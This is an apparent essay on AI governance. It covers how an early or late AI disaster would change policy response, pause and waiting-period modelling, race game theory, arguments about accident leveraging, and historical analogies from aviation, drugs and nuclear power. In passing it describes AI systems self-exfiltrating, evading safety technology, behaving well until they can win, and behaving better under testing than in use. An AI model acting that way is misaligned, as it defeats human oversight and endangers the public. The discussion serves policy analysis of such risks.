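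Forecasters have nevertheless shortened their timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and the other forecasters now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave this only a 50 percent chance before 2029. If they are right, the fast response to a disaster this month would take effect around the middle of the year such AI arrives, and the slow response about a year after that year ends.

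### What a pause buys

Developers can respond faster than legislators, but the time they gain depends on what they stop doing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can carry on with other work, so each week without pretraining gains only about 8 to 12 hours. The six weeks could still be worthwhile if the company used them to make that model safer.

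Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The aim is to slow the cycle in which AI helps build better AI. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it isn't much longer because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

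The forecasts for other milestones are similar. Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

So if developers adopted a 60-day wait after a late disaster, they might gain about four months, which is less time than the fast response in the table takes. Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his present proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is far shorter than that, so he doubts the country could safely slow down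 that long on its own.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

### Whether competitors would stop

Many people inside the industry want to slow down but don't expect companies to do it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. The US and Chinese governments did not agree. A company gives up very little by agreeing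 in public, and Anthropic's six-week delay is so far only a small test of whether one will give up something significant to slow down.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan (2025) uses a model of the race to argue that fear alone, such as the fear a disaster might cause, won't make competitors stop. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of human intellectual work. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth V and costs I to build. With probability π it is aligned and the players get its benefits, of which the follower's share is S. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe and each player loses D.

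leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first if leading has a higher payoff than following. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − 2S)πV − I. D cancels because the follower suffers the catastrophe as much as the leader does, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make following more attractive.

For example, suppose that AGI is worth 100 and costs 10, has an 80 percent chance of being aligned, and gives the follower nothing.

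| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 70 |

Both players expect a terrible result, yet each would still rather lead. Tan calls this range of conditions the "suicide region". With a catastrophe cost of 1,000, a player with no rival would deploy only if AGI were worth more than 262.5, while a player in a race would deploy if it were worth more than 12.5. If the cost rises to 10,000, the threshold without a rival rises to 2,512.5 and the threshold in a race stays the same, so the suicide region grows.

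In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race because a country that holds its fire can avoid the war, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason each side has to wait. Holding back in the AGI race gives no protection if the rival deploys anyway.

A warning shot could even speed up the race by making a catastrophe look worse. Suppose each player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70 percent. To each player, leading then seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the perceived harm of a catastrophe rises from 1,000 to 10,000, this reduction adds 1,000 to the advantage of leading instead of 100. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It is largest for the players who most fear a catastrophe and are most convinced that they are more careful than their rivals. Tan notes that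 several heads of AI companies have justified joining the race in roughly this way.

The result depends on what people learn from the disaster. Tan assumes that a warning shot makes them expect a worse catastrophe, which raises D. It could also convince them that their own AGI is less likely to be aligned, which lowers π, and π doesn't cancel. In the example, if both players came to put the chance of alignment at only 5 percent, the advantage of leading would fall from 70 to −5, and neither would want to go first. They would have to become very pessimistic, since leading is still better at anything above 10 percent. But a late disaster involving a misaligned system might make them that pessimistic, whereas the failure of an old hospital controller almost certainly wouldn't.

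The comparison also assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of success. In Tan's model, safety research improves that chance over time. If the players have reached an 80 percent chance of alignment and both then double their total research time, the chance rises to 96 percent. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, this cuts each player's expected loss from 200 to 40. Both players therefore gain a lot by waiting together, but only if each can be sure that the other is waiting.

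Tan thinks reliable monitoring could provide this assurance while both players are far from AGI. A leader that knows its rival can't deploy for years has time to be careful. Close to AGI, though, monitoring may do the opposite, because a player that learns the other is about to win may rush out an unsafe system. So however fast legislation moves, an early disaster has the advantage that it could prompt rivals to start monitoring each other while that still has a calming effect.

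### When restraint can hold

An earlier model has a more hopeful result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, also models two players who choose whether to develop AGI safely or to race. According to Tan's summary, cooperation can become stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

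The payoffs below are invented to show how this works. Here c is the expected loss from misalignment, which both players bear if either races.

| A player's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 50 | −c |
| Player races | 100 − c | 50 − c |

If c is 30, each player does better by racing, whatever the rival does. A player who races gets 70 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 20 instead of −30 if the rival races. In this prisoner's dilemma, both players race and get 20, although both would get 50 by holding back. If both players conclude from a disaster that c is really 80, racing against a rival who holds back yields only 20, so a player who trusts the rival to hold back will do the same. But racing against a rival who races still yields −30 instead of −80. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, and the outcome depends on what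 each player expects of the other.

Tan attributes the disagreement to the models describing different stages of the race. In the RAND model, the players haven't started and can still choose to cooperate, while in his they already expect their rival to continue. If that is right, the same disaster could have opposite effects at different times. Ten years before transformative AI, it might persuade governments not to start a full race. Two months before, each government might expect the other to finish regardless. The employees' statement suggests that the race is already well under way, but the heads of rival companies endorsed a slower pace so quickly that at least some of them probably thought coordination was possible.

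Both models treat the players as single decision-makers with fixed payoffs. Real governments can change the payoffs, and Tan proposes two ways. First, a regulator could require developers to deposit money before deployment and keep it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region entirely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe. Nobody could pay that for a global catastrophe, but Tan argues that smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

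The other way is to share the winnings. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 1,000, the follower would have to receive about 49 percent of AGI's value for the players to race as cautiously as a planner acting for both would want. A treaty that promised the loser nearly half would be very hard to negotiate, and probably impossible in two months. Tan concludes that a warning shot will help only if it is severe enough to make governments adopt measures like these.

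### What a late disaster has in its favour

A late disaster would still provide better evidence about the most dangerous systems than an early one would, and it would make strong measures easier to justify. Governments are usually better at responding to harm than at preventing harm nobody has seen, and after a late disaster campaigners could ask for a response to something that had just happened. Amodei has written that much stronger action may eventually be warranted, but that it would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about the danger to write rules. An early accident in a hospital would not provide that evidence or detail about the dangers that worry him most.

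AI could help with the response too. If AI tools halved the time investigators needed to establish the cause and find the fault, the fast schedule would shrink from about six months to five, and the slow one from 24 to 19. The tools would help less with the other steps, since legislators have to persuade each other and foreign governments have to agree. The same tools would also speed up AI research. If they cut the time-horizon doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, the five-month response would span 2.8 doublings, compared with 1.7 for the six-month response at the slower rate. The rules would arrive sooner but be further out of date.

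After a disaster caused by misalignment, investigators might also hesitate to trust help from AI, because the systems best able to analyse the disaster could be closely related to the one that failed. They could rely on older models that they trusted more, or have several developers' models check one another, but both precautions would take time. Lifland calls the companies' plans to use AI to accelerate safety research nebulous, and even allowing for them, he doubts that a solution is close.

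### Policies prepared in advance

Preparation could save much more time. If a law, an enforcement agency and an agreed remedy already existed, officials in the fast schedule would need only two weeks to establish that AI was responsible and two more to decide to act. They would finish in about a month, soon enough to respond to a disaster that happened two months before transformative AI.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They argue that even people who doubt a halt is needed should want the option. An Off Switch would let governments monitor frontier AI development and enforce restrictions on it. This is more practical while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, and it may not always take that many. Barnett and Scher also want governments and AI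 companies to prepare emergency plans to limit the immediate harm from an incident and learn the right lessons from it.

Companies could also commit themselves in advance. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes it, each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. The rule would already require the company to stop, so nobody would have to prove during a crisis that the next model was dangerous. Politicians could make similar promises, such as agreeing beforehand that an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers would trigger a pause. People can probably judge such an event more fairly before they know whose AI is involved and how much money is at stake.

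A rule prepared in advance can still have the wrong trigger or cover too little. A limit based only on pretraining loss would miss a danger that arose in later training, which would not change that loss. A rule that applied only after 50 deaths might do nothing about a system that had escaped without hurting anyone. A pause that covered pretraining but allowed research to continue would gain only a few days, as Anthropic's delay does. Governments could test for such gaps by rehearsing different disasters, and they have more time for this while transformative AI is still years away.

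An early disaster might motivate governments to prepare, but they can prepare without one. California passed its reporting law without one, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, which they wrote the world doesn't yet have. If the world still lacked those tools two months before transformative AI, a disaster might persuade every government to stop AI development, but they would have to spend the remaining time working out how.

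## The argument that failing early does less harm

An early disaster leaves more time to respond, and it would probably kill fewer people because weaker AI systems can do less damage. In a 2025 *Philosophical Studies* article, Cappelen and colleagues build on this to argue against much AI safety work. They reason that if AI is bound to fail badly at some point, measures that postpone the failure until AI is more powerful will make it worse. They present the argument as apparently sound but its conclusion as implausible, and challenge readers to find the faulty step.

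### The doomed climber

A rock climber is four feet up a climb she is certain not to finish, and she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher, but she would still fall. A fall from four feet would break a few bones, and a fall from much higher could kill her, so anyone who cares about her should refuse to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

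- A safety failure will happen.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect things to go.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument only requires high falls to be worse on average, so it allows for spikes and pillows at the foot of the cliff that could make some high falls less damaging than some low ones. It also doesn't apply to every precaution. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later. Cappelen and colleagues accept that maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger aircraft and therefore deadlier crashes, but most people think the benefits of air travel outweigh the occasional crash.

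In an invented example, a failure would kill 10,000 people at AI's present level of capability, 100,000 at the next level and 1 million at the one after that. Developers are considering a monitoring tool that catches every serious fault in present systems but is less reliable with stronger ones.

| | Chance that the first failure kills 10,000 | Chance that it kills 100,000 | Chance that it kills 1 million | Expected deaths |
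|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 50% | 50% | 0% | 55,000 |
| With the tool | 0% | 50% | 50% | 550,000 |

The tool does its job on present systems, and the expected death toll of the first failure is ten times as high.

Now suppose the tool gives researchers time to make AI permanently safe, with a 95 percent chance that they succeed and no failure ever happens. Expected deaths with the tool fall to 5 percent of 550,000, or 27,500. This is half the figure without it, so the developers should use it. The break-even point is a 90 percent chance of success. In general, if only the first failure counts, a measure that makes that failure r times as deadly must have a probability above 1 − 1/r of preventing failure altogether to reduce expected deaths. A modest chance of permanent safety isn't enough to defeat the argument under that condition.

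The argument also assumes that the damage from a failure keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that every fall from above a certain height is fatal, so climbing further makes no difference. They think the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could torture people instead of killing them. But if extinction is the worst realistic outcome, delay does no further harm once AI is powerful enough to cause it. Extinction in 2040 would be no worse than extinction in 2030, and people would have had ten more years. In that case, the argument supports early failure only while AI is too weak to kill everyone.

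### Stopping the climb

One reader, commenting on the paper's abstract on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected that the climber analogy fits the central safety measure under debate very poorly. That measure is a pause or halt in AI development, which is more like a friend persuading the climber to come down. In the numerical example, a lasting ban on anything stronger than present systems would limit the first failure to 10,000 deaths even if failure were certain. A ban doesn't make AI more powerful when it first fails, so the premise about safety measures is false for bans.

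The argument therefore applies to measures that let development continue, such as better monitoring. Cappelen and colleagues partly accept this, since they list hardware restrictions and a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their conclusion.

The argument is harder to apply to a temporary pause. If developers stopped for ten years and then continued with the same methods, the first failure would come ten years later but at the same level of capability. If they spent those years building better monitoring tools that still couldn't prevent a failure, AI would be more powerful when it first failed, and the argument would apply.

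### Safer systems and softer falls

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because they expect safety to improve faster than AI becomes more dangerous. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the next one would then tend to come later, when AI is more powerful. In the example, the possible death toll rises tenfold from one level to the next, so the chance of failure has to fall more than tenfold for expected deaths to fall. If it fell only from 10 percent to 5 percent, expected deaths would rise from 1,000 to 5,000.

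Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up:

- Safeguards depend on fallible people and devices. If an operator misses one alarm in a thousand, better software can't make a system that relies on that operator any more reliable.
- Near-perfect safety takes precision, and damage doesn't. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but almost any careless use of great power does harm.
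- AI could help with safety, but the balance between safety and danger would fluctuate. Superman may usually be stronger than his enemy Lex Luthor, but if both keep getting stronger, the later Luthor gains a brief advantage, the more damage he does.

These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make a disaster certain. Developers can combine safeguards. Two independent operators who each miss one alarm in a thousand would both miss only one in a million, although real operators may miss the same alarms because they rely on the same faulty screen. Safety can also improve quickly. In Anthropic's sandbox test, the rate of misbehaviour fell more than twelvefold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, which would be fast enough in the example above if the result held outside tests.

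Other people accept that AI will fail but hope to limit the damage. In the hospital case, manual ventilators and independent alarms would save patients however capable the controller was. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures like these unless they encourage faster AI development. But they doubt that such measures would do much against the largest disasters, and compare limiting that damage to undoing a ripple in a pond after throwing in a rock.

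They also warn that these measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which can do harm even if the average stays the same. Suppose the first failure would certainly have killed 100,000 people. If a measure instead made death tolls of 10,000 and 1 million equally likely, expected deaths would rise to 505,000. But they don't show that limiting damage usually has this effect, and they concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe. Handles fixed to the rock would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them if she fell. Manual ventilators might work the same way if hospital staff stayed in practice.

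### When the first failure is too mild

Another reply is that a worse first failure might teach people more. A climber who slips from four feet may learn little and keep using the same technique, but a broken ankle would force her to change it. Similarly, a safety measure that delayed the first AI failure until it was more serious might prevent a worse one later. Cappelen and colleagues call replies like this "holist" because they are based on all the consequences of a safety measure, not only the first failure.

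Their first answer is that the argument applies to every climb, so if chalk makes each fall worse, it makes a whole series of falls worse. But this assumes that one fall doesn't affect the next, which anyone who expects the climber to learn will reject. Their second answer, which is more convincing, is that people and organizations may learn too slowly to keep up with AI, so they might not learn from one failure in time for the next. That would count most against late failures, which leave the least time to learn.

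In a footnote, they consider the view that the first failure with safety measures would permanently end all climbing, whereas the first failure without them would be too mild to do so. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it.

If a later failure is more likely to prompt an effective response, that could outweigh the extra deaths it causes. Suppose that human extinction, killing 8 billion people, will follow unless the first failure prompts such a response. In the example, the early failure kills 55,000 people on average and the later one kills 550,000. Assume that the early failure has a 10 percent chance of prompting the response and the later one has a 20 percent chance. Total expected deaths are then about 7.2 billion if the failure comes early and 6.4 billion if it comes late. The later failure's 495,000 extra deaths barely affect the result.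 Failing early would lead to fewer expected deaths only if the later failure were less than about 0.006 percentage points more likely to prompt the response.

With different guesses, the early failure would be better, because a government with years left is more likely to complete its response than one with two months. So even if failing early does much less direct harm, that difference matters very little compared with the effect of failing early on the chance of extinction.

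Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point with an example. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Someone who wanted to make the first disaster as small as possible would therefore let the village die, even though saving it reduces the total harm from 432,000 deaths to 430,000. Cappelen and colleagues agree that you should save it.

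They reply that the future of AI is less certain than the terrorist's plan. An AI catastrophe might never come, and the loss of the village might lead the town to improve its security. If that gave the town more than a 1 in 15 chance of escaping, losing the village would reduce the expected loss, because 30,000 divided by 15 is 2,000. They add that preventing small AI disasters could make a large one happen sooner, because investors put more money into a technology that seems safe.

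Holists could still reply that AI's benefits might outweigh even a final catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on, since an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

### Accidents that lead to a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look more closely at how an accident might save people later. They describe four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientific obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, it might not want to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that did.

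They calculate the risk of destruction by multiplying the chances that each of these fails, assuming the earlier ones have failed. One of their illustrative estimates gives a ban a 30 percent chance of success, harmless goals 20 percent, oversight 10 percent and scientific obstacles 5 percent. The chance of destruction is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 48 percent. If an accident raised the chance of a ban to 50 percent, with the other figures unchanged, the risk would fall to about 34 percent. If it instead left people complacent and lowered the chance of a ban to 20 percent, the risk would rise to about 55 percent.

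A ban could result from careful reflection, or from AI systems themselves persuading people to stop. It could also follow an accident, which might convince the public of the danger and give rival countries an obvious point to agree on. According to *AI Survival Stories*, an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers can't prevent a repeat by adjusting the system. Small accidents are likely to happen but unlikely to lead to a ban, and the reverse is true of very large ones.

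By this standard, the hospital failure is a poor candidate. It is large, and investigators could probably trace it to the controller, but a new pressure sensor would fix it. If the first disaster is an ordinary accident, as seems fairly likely, it may well have a similarly narrow fix. A late disaster caused by misalignment would be harder to explain away. But people depend more on AI each year, so any ban would be easier to adopt after an early accident.

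The three philosophers use an imagined history to illustrate how preventing accidents can do harm. In 2030 an AI system tries to destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Nobody dies, so nobody restricts AI research. Ten years later a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The philosophers conclude that people who hope for a ban should do more "accident leveraging", or preparing to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should stop preventing accidents, because a given accident may bring negligible benefit and would hurt real people.

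Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that this would work. An AI company can present a small accident as a fixable fault, and a near-existential one may come too late for people to control the technology. The accident has to fall between these extremes, and it may never happen if dangerous systems behave well until they can win. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build a movement against frontier AI research on workers' anger at rapid job losses, which are harder to dismiss as a technical fault. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good case where unrest over automation led to a permanent ban on it. The closest they find is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers from pumping their own petrol. They also point out that angry American workers have little influence on Chinese policy.

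Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, raises a different problem in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Some risks build up gradually as AI spreads through connected institutions, much as banks became more fragile before the 2008 financial crisis. Such a system absorbs shocks until it reaches its tipping point, so there may be no earlier accident to learn from. For these risks, she recommends monitoring and stress tests like the ones central banks now run.

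For sudden catastrophes, though, Vredenburgh agrees that an accident is more likely than reflection to produce a ban. A cautious regulator might refuse to approve anything with a high enough chance of a terrible outcome, but each new AI system adds only a little risk. If a hundred systems each carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, a regulator who assessed them one at a time might approve them all, even though their combined risk would be nearly 10 percent.

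### Judging, hoping and allowing

Someone can judge an early disaster less bad than a late one without wanting either to happen. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has described a judgement of this kind by the head of an AI company, whom he didn't name. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, this executive expects no effective government intervention until there is a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear accident of 1986. The executive considers such a disaster the best case, because the alternative is a much bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe later. Russell gave a similar account to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, at an AI summit in India.

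The remark is second-hand and anonymous, and it leaves out the possibility that governments act without a disaster, as California did on a small scale. Russell himself doesn't consider waiting acceptable. Fortune (2026) reports that he called it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies gamble with everyone's lives.

Hoping for an early disaster goes further than judging it less bad than a late one. Holly Elmore refuses to hope for one because she finds it callous to wish for deaths that would make campaigning easier, and thinks doing so distracts campaigners from preventing those deaths. She also expects that the deaths would probably achieve nothing unless the public already understood the danger. It isn't callous in this way to hope only that a disaster will come early if it can't be prevented, but campaigners who counted on that might still put off the slow work of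 persuading people.

Vredenburgh imagines a regulator who believes that only an accident could bring about a ban, and who therefore keeps safety rules weak to allow one. This regulator intends the harm as a way of benefiting others, and so seems to treat the victims merely as a means. At least according to the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm differently from harm that is only foreseen, a regulator who kept the same rules weak to promote economic growth would not be using anyone in this way. But that regulator isn't trying to produce a useful accident, so a ban would depend on luck.

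The 3,000 hospital patients would die for the benefit of other people. The climbing analogy obscures this because the person who breaks an ankle at four feet is the same person who avoids a fatal fall.

A simple comparison of expected deaths would also justify far too much. If a ban would save 8 billion lives, raising the chance of one by just 1 in 2.7 million would seem to make letting the patients die worthwhile. The patients' deaths would be certain, but nobody can estimate the effect of a disaster that precisely, or even be sure that it would make a ban more likely.

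Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that preparing to use accidents doesn't mean causing them. They also say it doesn't mean allowing them in the morally relevant sense, which typically involves someone who is expected to help and knows that they could have prevented the accident. This defence is reasonable for a campaigner who drafts a law in advance, but it works less well for a regulator, whose job is to protect the public. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer making companies liable for accidents over licensing their products beforehand, partly because licensing would prevent more accidents. A regulator who chose liability for that reason would come very close to Vredenburgh's example.

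There is also a practical reason to keep preventing accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that people who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to use it as a convincing argument for safety. In the hospital near miss, the technician who shut the system off saved 3,000 people and would also be a credible witness to how close they came to dying. *AI Survival Stories* acknowledges that a near miss might be enough to bring about a ban. Near misses often reassure people instead, so campaigners would have to work hard to make this one alarming, but they could try without anyone having died.

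## Early and late disasters in other technologies

Other technologies have had disasters, some when they were new and some after they had spread around the world. These disasters can show whether lessons from early versions held for later ones, how long people took to act, and how long the action lasted. Some were too small to count as mid-sized, but the same questions apply to them.

### The Comet

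In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to enter passenger service. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta exactly a year later, killing 43 people. An Indian inquiry blamed the storm or the way the pilot had flown through it.

On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing 35. The fleet stopped flying while engineers made changes "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Their list of possible causes included metal fatigue (cracking under repeated stress) in the wings, but not in the fuselage. The Comets went back into service on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third broke up near Naples, killing 21.

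This time officials withdrew the Comet's certificate, and investigators looked for the cause before anyone flew it again. They put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The aircraft had made 1,230 real flights, and it withstood another 1,830 simulated ones before it split at the corner of a squarish window. Searchers then knew which part of the Elba wreck to look for, and the piece they found had a fatigue crack.

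De Havilland had tested the Comet more thoroughly than the law required, and its test cabin had lasted 16,000 simulated flights. But engineers had earlier raised the pressure in that cabin to twice the normal level, which made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. The cabins that passengers flew in had not been treated this way, and they wore out after about 1,000 flights. Developers face a similar problem if an AI model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

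In July 1956, two and a half years after the Elba crash, a new British rule required fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) list the Comet as the case that made engineers generally aware that aircraft have a limited fatigue life. According to *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, the manufacturers of the next big jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, learned from the Comet and added fail-safe features so that one crack wouldn't destroy the aircraft. They also took most of the sales. The FAA describes fail-safe design simply as the approach that Boeing and others followed in that period, so the Comet may be only part of the reason they adopted it.

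The lesson carried over well because metal fatigue works in much the same way in a larger aircraft. Investigators also understood the machine well enough to find the fault, as they did after the Apollo 1 fire. But later jets still had accidents caused by fatigue in other parts of the aircraft. In 1977 a Boeing 707 lost part of its tail, and in 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage came off a Boeing 737. Modern standards therefore assume that cracks will form and require the structure to stay safe until the next inspection.

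### Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first effective drugs against bacterial infections. In 1937 an American company, S. E. Massengill, wanted to sell it as a liquid, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell but not the toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The law didn't require safety tests, and officials could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

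A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug is safe before selling it. President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, about eight months after doctors first reported the deaths.

The law later kept a very different drug, thalidomide, off the American market. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. Her first specific worry was nerve damage in adults, and nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects. She was still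 refusing approval when the German company withdrew the drug in November 1961. Officials identified 17 affected babies in the United States, whose mothers had taken trial tablets or got the drug abroad.

The 1938 law protected people from a danger that Congress hadn't imagined, because it covered every new drug, whatever it contained, and gave an official grounds to delay approval. The narrow technical lesson, not to put diethylene glycol in medicine, has protected people less well. Manufacturers have repeatedly used the chemical since, through carelessness or fraud, and investigators linked contaminated syrups to the deaths of dozens of children in Haiti in the 1990s and in the Gambia in 2022. The law protected only Americans, however. Twenty years after the sulfanilamide deaths, West Germany still had no comparable system for approving drugs.

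Thalidomide in turn changed American law, even though Kelsey had kept it off the market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, and his bill was making little progress. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* reported how Kelsey had blocked the drug, and President Kennedy signed a version of the bill in October. The law required, and still requires, companies to prove that a drug works as well as that it is safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously they could start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time.

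The near-miss experiments suggest why this escape alarmed Americans instead of reassuring them. Photographs of the children in Europe showed them what had almost happened. But the reform didn't match the failure very well. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver and his allies used the alarm to pass a reform they already wanted.

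### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

By 1979, nuclear power was more mature than jet travel had been in 1954. Britain had opened the first large nuclear power station in 1956, and dozens of reactors were running in the United States. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and most later studies found no effect on public health.

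Operators had made the same mistake eighteen months earlier. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then warned in writing that operators needed clearer instructions, but more than a year later nobody had passed the warning on to Three Mile Island.

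The meltdown got much more attention. A presidential commission reported within seven months and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of faults, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse would reach everyone. The institute still operates, and no American power reactor has melted down since.

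The companies had good reasons to cooperate. Another accident at any plant could have led the government to close every plant, and most of the companies had local monopolies, so they lost little business by sharing safety information. AI companies also risk a public backlash against the whole industry, but they compete directly for customers, and a company that shared what it learned from an accident might help its rivals build better models.

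None of this prevented a far worse accident elsewhere. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a safety test. About 30 people died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. The reactor was very different from the one in Pennsylvania. At low power, its output could surge as the cooling water turned to steam, and inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly make the surge worse. It also lacked an American-style containment building. Better training in reading water levels would not have fixed these faults.

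Soviet engineers had more relevant warnings from their own reactors. In 1975, an accident near Leningrad damaged the fuel in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 revealed the problem with the control rods. But the authorities kept the Leningrad accident secret, and the operators at Chernobyl didn't know what their control rods could do, so the warnings didn't help them.

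After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers modified the control rods and fuel of the remaining reactors of the same type, and several were still running in Russia in 2025. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two international conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping each other respond to them. Here too, much of the text was ready, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

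Some countries decided to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and their last reactors closed by 1990. Swedes had voted to phase it out in 1980, the year after Three Mile Island, and their parliament set a deadline of 2010. By then Sweden had closed only two of its twelve reactors, and in 2010 parliament decided to allow new reactors to replace old ones. A ban after an early AI disaster might also be reversed before it was fully carried out if politicians gave themselves decades to do it.

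### SARS, MERS and a mild influenza

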